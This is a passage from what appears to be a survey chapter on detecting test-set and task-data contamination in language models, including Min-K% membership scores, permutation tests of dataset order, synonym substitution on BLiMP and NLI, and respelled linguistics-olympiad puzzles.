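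The method agreed with human experts in all 14 cases for GPT-4 and 13 for GPT-3.5. But the experts applied the same rule to the model's completions, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match but doesn't show that the verdicts about the training data were right. A better check was to train GPT-3.5 on samples from three datasets that it had not reproduced before, after which it reproduced at least one example from each. But this is an easier case than ordinary pretraining, because the training text included each dataset's name and the test came soon after training.

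A model can also fail a completion test because its developer has tried to prevent it from reciting training text. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried the original ChatGPT prompt on GPT-4, the model gave details such as the format but never produced examples from the datasets. They think the cause was probably safety filters against reproducing copyrighted text. Their own prompt worked on the same datasets, so the earlier failures didn't mean that GPT-4 hadn't been trained on those datasets.

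### Averaging the least likely tokens

*Membership inference* is the general problem of working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest approach is to check how probable the model finds the text, but plain, predictable text gets a high probability even if it is new. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the most surprising tokens. (Blevins and Zettlemoyer are among the co-authors.) A new text will usually contain a few words that the model didn't expect, while a text from the training data should contain fewer. Their score is

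Min-K%(x) = (1 / |M|) × Σ log p(x_i | all earlier tokens)

where M is the k% of tokens in the text x with the lowest probabilities, |M| is the number of tokens in M, and the sum runs over those tokens. They use k = 20.

Here is a ten-token sentence with invented log probabilities from two models, one of which had the sentence in its training data.

| Token | Not in training data | In training data |
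|---|---|---|
| They | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| fish | **−5.2** | **−3.1** |
| here | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| every | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| summer | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| with | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| their | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| old | **−4.0** | −2.7 |
| wooden | −3.3 | **−2.9** |
| nets | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Min-20% | −4.6 | −3.0 |

Twenty per cent of ten tokens is two, so each score is the average of the two lowest values, shown in bold. With a threshold of −4, the researcher would correctly classify the sentence as new to the first model and familiar to the second.

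The sign of the score is easy to get wrong. With this formula, a higher score (closer to zero) suggests that the text was in the training data. The algorithm in Shi and colleagues' appendix uses −log p instead, which makes the scores positive, so a higher score suggests that the text was not in the training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) combines this formula with the appendix's decision rule, which, taken literally, would reverse every classification.

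### Seen and unseen, or old and new

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, which they built from 788 Wikipedia articles about events. Half the articles are old enough to have been in the tested models' training data, and the other half cover events after January 1, 2023, too recent to have been included. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the probability of the whole text. AUC is the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than a new one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of new texts, Min-K% correctly flagged only 22% of the old ones.

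Min-K% did better on benchmark questions that the researchers had planted. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model further on 27 million tokens, with 200 examples from each of four datasets mixed in. Min-K% distinguished these from other examples of the same datasets with an average AUC of 0.86, but its performance depended on how strongly each training step changed the model. With a learning rate ten times lower, the AUC on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

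WikiMIA has a more basic problem. Articles about 2023 mention different people and events from articles about 2015, so a method could separate the two groups by detecting newness, whatever the model had read. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simple classifier separated the groups almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks of this kind, based only on which words each text contained and without using the language model.

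A fairer test would take seen and unseen texts at random from the same source. Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, makes this possible because its developers set aside a random part of the data. *Hubble* (2025) reports that most membership tests do only marginally better than chance on Pythia. Some researchers object that such a comparison removes differences, such as age and topic, that would help identify seen texts in practice. That objection may be reasonable for someone checking whether a book was used without permission, but a linguist needs to know whether the model was trained on particular sentences, which their age or topic can't show.

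The best evidence on what is achievable comes from Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their method needs many *reference models*, some trained on a given text and some not, to show how probable the text is in each case. They trained reference models of up to a billion parameters on text from the C4 web corpus. The method worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Outsiders could not do this for a leading commercial model, because they would have to train many similar models on similar data.

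Newer methods haven't changed the situation much. *Gap-K%* (2026) still uses WikiMIA as one of its two benchmarks. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives Min-K% scores of about 51 to 63 on five open models, including GPT-NeoX, where 50 is chance. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% is also biased, tending to class unseen text as training data if it consists of common words. This is a problem for using it on BLiMP, whose short sentences contain many common words.

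These tests can't be run on many commercial models. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that commercial interfaces typically return only text, without the token probabilities that most of the methods need. Researchers must then rely on completion tests, which are also the easiest to defeat by training a model not to recite its training data.

### Checking the published order

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test a whole dataset at once. If the order of its examples is arbitrary, a model that has never read the file has no reason to give the published order a higher probability than any other. A model that has read the file may have learned which example follows which. The researcher joins the examples into one long text, computes its log probability, and repeats this for many random orders. Then

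p = (1 + shuffled orders more probable than the published one) ÷ (1 + shuffled orders tried)

If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of 99 shuffled ones, p is 1/100. A model that hadn't been trained on the file would produce a result that extreme only 1% of the time.

Getting a much smaller p this way would take a very large number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into pieces. For each piece, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference across pieces is above zero.

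They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 examples each. The test did not detect the test sets that appeared only once in the training data (p = 0.16 to 0.48), but it found very strong evidence of those that appeared ten or more times. In a second experiment with fewer copies, it detected some test sets that appeared twice and became fairly reliable at about four copies.

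The guarantee against false alarms makes this test much better than Min-K%, but only if the order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to leave out 14 parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the test flagged them in control models that couldn't have been trained on them. They found little sign of contamination in four public models. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, is borderline given how many tests they ran.

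By contrast, when Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) applied the test to seven models and seven benchmarks in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, it indicated contamination in 45 of the 49 combinations. These were mostly newer models, so some of the contamination may be real. But XQuAD, one of the benchmarks, has several questions about the same paragraph. If these questions are next to each other in the file, even a model that has never read it would probably assign that order a higher probability. Ahuja and colleagues report no control model, so it's hard to tell how many of the 45 are false alarms.

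The same problem is worse in treebanks. The sentences in CoNLL-2003 and GUM come from whole documents, so shuffling them would make the text incoherent, and any competent language model would give the original order a higher probability. Shuffling whole documents would avoid most of this, though the documents might still be ordered by topic or date. BLiMP suits the test better because a script generated its sentences independently. The researcher would only have to remove the item numbers first.

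### Two checks by parsing researchers

Matsuda and colleagues, who trained language models to parse, checked for contamination from the English Web Treebank in two ways. First, they saved each model at several points during this training and looked for suspiciously good results near the start. The models tagged accurately almost as soon as they had learned the output format, but their accuracy on heads and relations rose more gradually. The researchers therefore suspected earlier exposure to tagging but not to parsing.

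The early success at tagging is consistent with earlier exposure, but it doesn't show whether that success came from treebanks, dictionaries or general knowledge of the language. The slow start on heads is also ambiguous. To give a head, the model has to write the head word's position in the sentence as a number, and it could need some practice to do that reliably even if it had read many treebank files.

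As a second check, they trained each model again with the test set included. They reasoned that this should hardly help a model that had already learned the answers.

| Model | Tags, without test set | Tags, with test set | LAS, without test set | LAS, with test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 98.3% | 99.3% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 98.5% | 88.7% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 98.7% | 88.9% | 94.1% |
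| gemma-2-9b | 98.0% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% |

LAS, the share of words with the right head and relation, rose by 2.3 to 5.2 points. This is good evidence that the models couldn't already recall most of the answers they had been getting wrong. It is weaker evidence on whether the test set was in their pretraining data, because a model could have seen the file once among trillions of tokens, retained little of it, and still gained a lot from seeing it again.

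The gains also don't support treating tagging and parsing differently. Tagging improved by fewer points, but it had less room to improve. For gpt-4o-mini, adding the test set removed 59% of the tagging errors and 57% of the parsing errors. The share removed was also slightly larger for tagging in the other three models. The learning curves are therefore the only grounds for the suspicion about tagging.

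Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 correct its own parse trees, ran Min-K% on Llama-3-8B to check the Penn Treebank and two other collections for signs of contamination.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 7.13 |
| Chinese Penn Treebank | 8.95 |
| Multi-domain treebank | 9.53 |
| Penn Treebank | 9.59 |

Zhang and colleagues take a higher score to mean that a text is less likely to have been in the training data. This is correct for their scores, although a higher score means the opposite in Shi and colleagues' main formula. Their scores are positive, and an average of log probabilities can't be, so they must have used the version with the minus sign.

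Their conclusion that Llama-3-8B probably wasn't trained on the treebanks is still poorly supported. They use WikiMIA as an example of text the model was trained on, although half of its articles were included because earlier models couldn't have been trained on them. Llama-3 came out in 2024 and may have been trained on some of those too, but the comparison doesn't show how many. Wikipedia articles also differ from treebank sentences in style and length. The first words of any text are hard to predict and make up a larger part of a short text, so single sentences could get higher scores whether or not the model was trained on them.

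The check also covered only the sentences, not their trees, so even a reliable negative result would rule out only source-text overlap, which does little harm to a parsing test. That result would also apply only to Llama-3-8B, the weakest parser in the study, with an F1 of 11.6 on the Penn Treebank, and not to GPT-4, which produced the main results.

A better comparison would run the test on the annotated trees themselves and on new trees drawn for similar sentences. If the two sets matched in length and style, a clear difference in scores would be hard to explain unless the model had seen the annotated trees in training.

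### When a test finds nothing

How much a negative result means depends on how often the test would have found real contamination. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a text was or wasn't in the training data, and that Min-K% performs as it did on WikiMIA, finding 22% of seen texts and wrongly flagging 5% of unseen ones. After a negative result, the chance that the model had read the text is

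0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.95) = 45%

so the researcher has learned almost nothing. A positive result would raise the chance to about 81%, and even that is generous, because WikiMIA makes the task too easy.

Oren and colleagues' test can support a stronger conclusion, because they planted known test sets in training data and measured how many copies the test needed to detect them. They infer that most of the benchmarks probably didn't appear more than 2 to 10 times in the public models' training data. A benchmark could still have appeared once, or its examples could have appeared in a different order or in different words.

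Sainz and colleagues speculate that contamination too faint to detect may also be too faint to raise the score. This is plausible for test-set leakage, since a model that can't recall the answers can't copy them. It is much less plausible for task-data contamination, which can help even when the model doesn't recall particular examples.

A negative result could be misleading for a model like GPT-NeoX. Completion and membership tests on GUM should correctly find nothing, even though the model's training corpus, the Pile, contains many lines from other treebanks. Someone without access to the Pile might have concluded that the model had learned to tag from ordinary text.

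In the ChatGPT experiment, Sainz and colleagues called a dataset "suspicious" if the model produced its format or identifiers but no real examples. For ACE05, another dataset for extracting information from text, ChatGPT invented an example in a valid format. This kind of result is weaker, and poor evidence of test-set leakage, but it is more useful here. If a model given no demonstrations can write valid ten-field treebank lines for a new sentence, it has almost certainly learned the format from treebank files or from descriptions of them.

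## Comparing familiar, altered and newly written test items

If a model scores well only because it read the test items in pretraining, it should be most accurate on the items that are most common in the corpus, and less accurate when researchers alter the items or replace them with new ones. A model that has learned general rules should do about equally well on common, rare, altered and new items. Comparing accuracy across these groups can therefore show whether exposure affected the score, whereas a corpus search can only show that exposure happened.

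The comparison is fair only if the items are equally hard in other ways, and they seldom are. Text that is common on the web tends to describe ordinary things in ordinary words, so it may be easier even for a model that has never read it. Altering a sentence can make it odd or wrong. New items may be easier or harder than the old ones because different people wrote them. One remedy is to give both the old and new items to people, who presumably haven't memorised either, and see how much harder they find the new ones.

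### Popular and unpopular items

*Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) compares models' accuracy on test items with common and uncommon wording. It tests four open models whose training data are public: OLMo 1B and 7B, trained on Dolma, and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, trained on the Pile.

Four of the eight tasks came from BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs. Three test agreement: between determiner and noun ("that museum"), between subject and verb, and between a reflexive pronoun and the word it refers to (*anaphor agreement*). The fourth tests *argument structure*, which includes whether a verb can take an object. The other four tasks need more than grammar. In LAMBADA, the model must give the last word of a story passage. In PIQA it must choose the more sensible way to do a practical task, and in COPA the more likely cause or effect of an event. In WinoGrande it must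 work out who or what a pronoun refers to.

To measure how common an item's wording is, Ruzzetti and colleagues split it into overlapping sequences of seven tokens and looked up how often each occurs in the corpus. They divided the counts for the whole test set into ten equal groups, so that each sequence g gets a popularity from 1 (rarest) to 10. The score for an item x is the average:

IPS(x) = (1 / |G|) × Σ popularity(g)

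IPS stands for "instance popularity score", and G is the set of seven-token sequences in x. An item with three sequences in groups 9, 5 and 1 scores 5. When the model has to choose between two options, what matters is how much more popular the correct one is:

advantage = (IPS(correct) − IPS(wrong)) ÷ IPS(correct)

If the correct option scores 5 and the wrong one 4, the advantage is 0.2.

Models generally did better on the more popular half of each test. The difference reached about 20% on PIQA but was small on BLiMP and WinoGrande. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that familiar wording matters less for grammar than for tasks that depend on meaning and world knowledge.

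Seven tokens is a poor choice of length for BLiMP because its sentences are short and often strange, so few of their seven-token sequences occur elsewhere. Among the BLiMP items that models later failed in altered form, the average popularity was between 1.1 and 2.7 out of 10, compared with 5.3 to 5.9 for LAMBADA. If most sentences are close to the minimum, the "popular" half is hardly more popular than the other half. The measure would also miss sequences of two or three words, such as *dogs bark*, which can be enough to favour the right verb.

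High counts are also ambiguous, because they could come from stock phrases or from copies of the benchmark. Elazar and colleagues found all of COPA's test questions in one web corpus, so the counts may partly measure test-set leakage.

### Swapping in synonyms

Next, Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs in the test items with synonyms, leaving names and auxiliary verbs unchanged. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For each word, a language model selected the WordNet meaning that fitted the sentence, and a program then picked a synonym at random from that group and gave it the right ending. "Vanessa did explore that museum" became "Vanessa did search that museum", and in another item "arrested" became "collared". The synonyms were usually rarer than the original words. Ruzzetti and colleagues reasoned that the changes should hardly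 affect a model that had learned general rules.

All four models did worse on every task. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B. The last column subtracts the 50% that guessing would score, except on LAMBADA, where a guess almost never succeeds.

| Task | Original | With synonyms | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 80.0% | 58.0% | 27.5% | 73% |
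| LAMBADA | 67.1% | 48.9% | 27.1% | 27% |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 62.6% | 16.8% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 60.7% | 56.4% | 7.2% | 41% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 87.2% | 74.7% | 14.4% | 34% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.5% | 82.2% | 13.0% | 28% |
| Argument structure | 81.2% | 70.8% | 12.8% | 33% |

The four models lost 16% to 27.5% of their scores on COPA, LAMBADA and PIQA, and about 7% to 16% on the BLiMP tasks. Ruzzetti and colleagues explain the small loss on WinoGrande by saying that resolving a pronoun is partly a matter of grammar. A simpler explanation is that Pythia 6.9B started only 11 points above chance on WinoGrande, so its score had little room to fall. It lost a larger share of those 11 points than of its above-chance points on the BLiMP tasks in the table.

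The table leaves out anaphor agreement because the published scores for it conflict. In the main results, Pythia 6.9B's accuracy falls from 74.25% to 66.05%, a relative loss of 11%, but the stated loss is 6.95%. Elsewhere in the paper, the models' original accuracy on this task is about 99%. A 6.95% loss from 99.25% would leave 92.35%, which fits the separate experiments in which replacing only the nouns lowered accuracy by 2.67% and replacing only the verbs lowered it by 4.38%. So the stated loss is probably right and the printed accuracies wrong. The other three models have the same discrepancy, with stated losses of 7.5% to 8.5% where the printed accuracies imply 11% to 14%. Without this task, the 7% to 16% range of losses narrows to 12% to 16%.

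### Does the synonym fit the grammar?

Words with the same meaning don't always fit the same sentence. *Say* and *tell* are close in meaning, but "She told him the answer" is grammatical and "She said him the answer" isn't. *Clothes* is plural and *clothing* isn't, so swapping them turns "these clothes" into "these clothing". If a swap makes the good sentence of a minimal pair ungrammatical, the pair no longer has a right answer, and neither choice should count as an error by the model.

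Ruzzetti and colleagues checked that the swaps preserved meaning, partly by asking Llama-3.1-8B to compare 50 original and altered sentences from each subtask. It judged that about 95% kept their meaning. They didn't check the grammar or report whether both sentences in a test pair received the same synonym. If the synonyms differed, the two sentences would differ in more than the grammatical contrast.

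Anaphor agreement offers some indirect evidence that broken sentences caused part of the loss in accuracy on other BLiMP tasks. In "Raymond hasn't referenced himself", the agreement is between *Raymond* and *himself*. The procedure replaces neither word, and a new verb can hardly break the agreement. If the stated losses are right, the models lost the least accuracy on this task, which fits that explanation. But if the printed accuracies are right, the loss is about as large as on the other tasks and the argument fails.

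Collecting people's judgements of the altered pairs would show how many are still valid. Until then, the 12% to 16% is best treated as an upper limit on how much these models' grammar scores depended on familiar words. Even at that limit, most of the score remains, since all four models still scored above 82% on determiner–noun agreement with synonyms.

The claim that popularity explains the errors has a similar problem. Items that models got right in the original and wrong with synonyms had become significantly less popular, but so had nearly all items, because synonyms are rarer. The useful comparison would be with items that the models still got right after the swap. If those had lost just as much popularity, popularity wouldn't explain the errors.

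### Recitation and accuracy

Ruzzetti and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the original items. They gave each model the first half of an item, then checked whether it reproduced the second half exactly and measured the probability it assigned to that half. They also used two membership scores, one for how well the model predicted the whole item and one for how much better it predicted the item than slightly reworded versions. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these scores whether an answer would be correct.

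The regression did no better than always predicting "correct". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when a model is right 95% of the time, "correct" is nearly always the best prediction even if the scores contain some information. AUC avoids this problem, and several scores reached an AUC of about 60 on agreement tasks, where chance is 50. So verbatim memorisation had at most a weak relation to accuracy. Fitting the same regression to popularity would have made the comparison fairer, but Ruzzetti and colleagues didn't do this.

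They compared accuracy on items with low and high memorisation scores. The results are labelled as Pythia 6.9B's, but on every task their average matches OLMo 7B's accuracy, so the label is probably wrong. On PIQA, the model was 7 points less accurate on items whose second half it gave a higher probability. On argument structure, however, it was nearly 8 points more accurate on items that it predicted much better than their reworded versions.

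### Taking away the words that matter

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) made much more drastic changes, removing all the nouns or all the verbs from test items or shuffling the words. Earlier work had shown that models such as BERT and RoBERTa, trained on a task, keep much of their accuracy even when people find the altered items difficult or impossible. A large language model might do so because it saw the original item in pretraining and recognises it despite the changes.

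The study's main task was *natural language inference*, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). This task requires world knowledge as well as grammar. To know that "The dog slept in the garden" rules out "The dog spent the day indoors", a reader must understand the sentences and know that gardens are outdoors. The study is relevant to grammar tests mainly because it distinguishes between explanations that apply to any benchmark.

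The study covered two sets of inference problems. For MNLI, crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. For ANLI, a later set collected in three rounds, writers tried to fool strong models, which removed many easy clues. The eight language models were Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, two sizes of OLMo 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. To compare models with different starting points, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis computed the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

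R = 100 × (score on altered items − chance) ÷ (score on original items − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 90.8% on MNLI and 73.3% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so R is 40 ÷ 57.5, or 70%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had to correct for models' bias towards particular answers. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI items. As with yes/no questions about grammar, a biased model may still be able to tell the items apart. Where they had the probabilities, they therefore subtracted each answer's average score before picking the highest. This raised the share that DeepSeek kept on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

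On items without nouns, the seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. RoBERTa, which was trained on the task, similarly kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Model size made little difference, since the two OLMo models kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but that result comes from just 400 items per task.

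### Three signs of contamination

MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation was an obvious suspect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for it in three ways.

Qwen had to guess one hidden word in each item. It was right on 43% to 70% of the items with two sentences, mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word occurred nowhere else in the item, accuracy fell to between 23% and 35%, and accuracy on MNLI was similar to that on the other benchmarks.

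They also used Min-K%++, a refinement of the test based on a text's least probable tokens. OLMo 3 32B seemed most familiar with the first two rounds of ANLI, but Qwen showed no such pattern.

Finally, they searched the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the closest available match for OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 21% of MNLI's. Part of the gap may come from length, because a premise of fewer than 13 words can't match. ANLI's premises in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia, so these matches reflect overlap with the source text and don't show that the corpus contains ANLI. Hypotheses are better evidence of whether a corpus contains a benchmark, because people wrote them for it. Only 18 of MNLI's 448 longer hypotheses matched, whereas nearly all should have if the corpus had contained a complete copy of these test items.

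So after the nouns were removed, models did worse on the benchmark with more familiar text. Familiarity made no clear difference within a benchmark either. For each of the four open models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, on MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI, under five kinds of alteration. Of the 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4. The average difference was less than one point.

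This is good evidence that seeing the premises in training didn't help the models. There were too few matches to test whether seeing the hypotheses and labels helped. Half of the comparisons involve Qwen and Muse Glimmer, whose training data are secret, so OLMo 2's data could serve only as a proxy for theirs.

### Cues in the dataset

Besides general knowledge and memorisation, a third possible explanation for a correct answer is that the item's wording contains a cue to it. People asked to write a contradiction often just add *not* or *never*. Suppose the premise is "The dog slept in the garden" and the hypothesis is "The dog never went outside." Without nouns, these become "The slept in the" and "The never went outside." Nobody could tell what happened, but *never* still suggests "contradiction". Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut* or an *annotation artefact*. A model can use it without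 understanding the sentence, even on an item that was not in its training data.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested how well such cues predict the label by training a simple classifier on only the words of the hypothesis. It scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42% to 43% on ANLI. Since the label depends on the premise, it should have scored about 33%.

They called the items that this classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard". If cues explain why models still do well without nouns, scores should fall less on easy items than on hard ones, but only while the cue words remain. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B's score on MNLI fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and with the premise removed, it fell 18.1 points less. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes cue words such as *not* and *never*, and the score then fell more on easy items than on hard ones. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same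 reversal. The other models mostly didn't show the pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o's score fell 9.2 points *more* on easy items when nouns were removed. For those models, MNLI alone can't rule out memorisation.

Grammar benchmarks also contain shortcuts. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, for example, beat GPT-2 on BLiMP with rules based on word position. Removing words is a poor way to look for such shortcuts, because it can make the original labels wrong. RoBERTa's score for judging whether sentences are acceptable (a correlation with the right answers, where 100 is perfect) fell from 58.8 to 15.3 without nouns and to 1.7 with the words shuffled. But a sentence without its nouns is usually unacceptable, so the model is right to change its answer.

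### New items in the old style

For a more direct test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 items that none of the models could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses, either following MNLI's instructions and examples or avoiding known cues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended answer. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid known cues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

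If performance on MNLI held up without nouns because the models had memorised the items, it should fall on all the new items when nouns are removed. If it held up because the models used cues, it should also hold up on the new items written in MNLI's style. The table shows how much of their above-chance performance the models kept without nouns.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without cues |
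|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |

Every model kept at least as much on the new items in MNLI's style as on MNLI itself, so a model could keep that much without having read the items before. Every model kept less on the items without cues. But when only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the items without cues (62% to 74%) than on the new items in MNLI's style (42% to 59%).

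The cues don't explain everything, because the models kept far more of their accuracy on the new items without cues than on ANLI. One reason may be that the new items are easy, since the models got 93% to 100% of them right when the words were intact. Discarding items on which the volunteers disagreed with the intended answer would tend to leave the easy ones. Most items were checked by only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The hypotheses without cues were also longer than those with cues. The difference between the two styles was small in some models, at four points for DeepSeek, but it went the same way in all eight, which is more persuasive than the size of any one gap.

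High accuracy on the items without cues also shows that these models can draw the inference when there is no obvious shortcut. They may use a cue on MNLI without needing it, and their scores on the benchmark don't show whether they used the cue or drew the inference.

Models can also answer correctly after information is removed from a test item by using knowledge from training. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when all the evidence was removed. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models' medical knowledge is the most likely explanation.

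New items rule out test-set leakage but not task-data contamination. A model could have learned that *never* goes with "contradiction" from MNLI's training examples, if those were in its pretraining corpus, or it could have worked this out from what the words mean. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched only for test items, so they didn't check for the training examples. GPT-NeoX's tagging test had the same limitation, since the Pile contained lines from other treebanks but apparently not the test sentences.

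### Languages with little text online

Another way to find unfamiliar material is to use languages that a model has hardly read. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LINGGYM*, took 19,612 example sentences from published grammars of 18 such languages. Linguists print these examples with a *gloss*, a line that gives the meaning or function of each part of each word. Here are the two words of a sentence from Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, with their glosses and what they mean in English:

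| Word | Gloss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| mï | 3SG.SUBJ | "it", as the subject |
| anma=p-na | good=COP-IRR | "will be good" |

*COP* marks a form of "to be", and *IRR* marks something that hasn't happened. Yang and colleagues hid one word and had ten models choose it from four options, first using only the sentence and then with more help.

| Information in the prompt | Lowest score | Highest score |
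|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Plus glosses | 30.8% | 48.2% |
| Plus the grammar's explanation | 39.4% | 65.5% |
| Plus English translation | 50.3% | 81.2% |

Given only the sentence, every model scored above the 25% expected from guessing. The grammars are openly available on GitHub, and Yang and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the pretraining data probably included some of the languages.

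Correct answers could equally come from cues in the items. Yang and colleagues built one wrong option to resemble the right answer in form and another to resemble it in meaning. The right answer may therefore have the most in common with the other options, and a model could favour it without knowing any of the language. A solver can also sometimes match a prefix or suffix in an option to one on a neighbouring word in the sentence.

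Some of the languages also resemble well-known ones. In Pichi, "This girl is really too lean" is *Di gɛ́l pikin ova-dráy ó*, and a model that knows English can guess much of that. Papuan Malay is related to Malay and Indonesian, which are common on the web. Together, Pichi and Papuan Malay supply a third of the examples. However, scores with glosses and explanations were fairly similar across languages, so resemblance to a well-known language can't fully explain them.

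DeepSeek-R1 32B's score rose from 39.6% to 81.2% when it was given glosses, explanations and translations, so it evidently used them. But the translation usually still contained the meaning of the hidden word, which made part of the task matching an English word to its gloss.

### The same puzzle in a different spelling

Changing the spelling of a language is a neater way to keep a model from using what it knows about it. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver works out the rules and applies them to new cases. *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) had already tested models on such puzzles in more than 90 languages, most of them little documented.

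The new spelling must preserve whatever the solution depends on. One puzzle is about the Turkish suffix meaning "without", which is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı, so *ev* ("house") gives *evsiz* ("homeless"). If e and i become o and u, *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz*, and a solver can still find the rule. If e became o but i became a, the result would be *ovsaz*, and the vowels would no longer follow the pattern. Experts wrote separate rules for every puzzle, kept the names of people and any borrowed words that solvers might need, and removed the name of the language. With up to six respellings of each puzzle, there were 6,995 questions, including the originals.

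| Solvers and problems | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 82 published problems | about 59% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking), five unpublished problems | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five unpublished problems | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, five unpublished problems | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini (high), five unpublished problems | 10% | 8% |
| People, six easy problems | 21.7% | 16.0% |
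| All models, the same six problems | 27.8% | 15.0% |

The unpublished problems were from the 2025 competition and hadn't yet appeared online. Respelling lowered scores on these too, so memorised answers can't be the only reason for the drop. Knowledge of the languages is a better explanation. Scores fell by nearly 60 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles, and on the harder problems the drop was larger for languages with more speakers. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got some of the originals right, such as translating "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

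But respelling could also make a puzzle harder for a solver who doesn't know the language. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people who spoke only English one of six easy problems each, in either the old or the new spelling. Those with the new spelling scored 5.7 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The models lost 12.8 points on the same problems, so only about half of their drop seems to come from being unable to use their knowledge of the language.

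Even that estimate is uncertain, because people scored so low that they had little room to do worse (guessing would have scored 9.2%). Khouja and colleagues also give a second set of figures for the models on these six problems, in which scores fell from 45% to 37%, and add that models trained to reason lost about as much as people did. If that is right, the unfamiliar spelling could explain the reasoning models' entire drop, at least on easy puzzles in obscure languages.

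Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits familiar words into useful pieces but may split respelled words badly. Khouja and colleagues gave one model, Aya-23-35B, the puzzles letter by letter, and its score didn't improve with either the original or the altered spelling. But its scores were 9% or lower, so the test could hardly have shown much.

### Problems that nobody had published

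GPT-5 scored highest in the new spelling, but it scored less than 31% on the hardest problems. Newer models are much better at puzzles of this kind. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The problems were new and confidential, and members of the olympiad's jury uploaded them directly, so no model could have trained on them.

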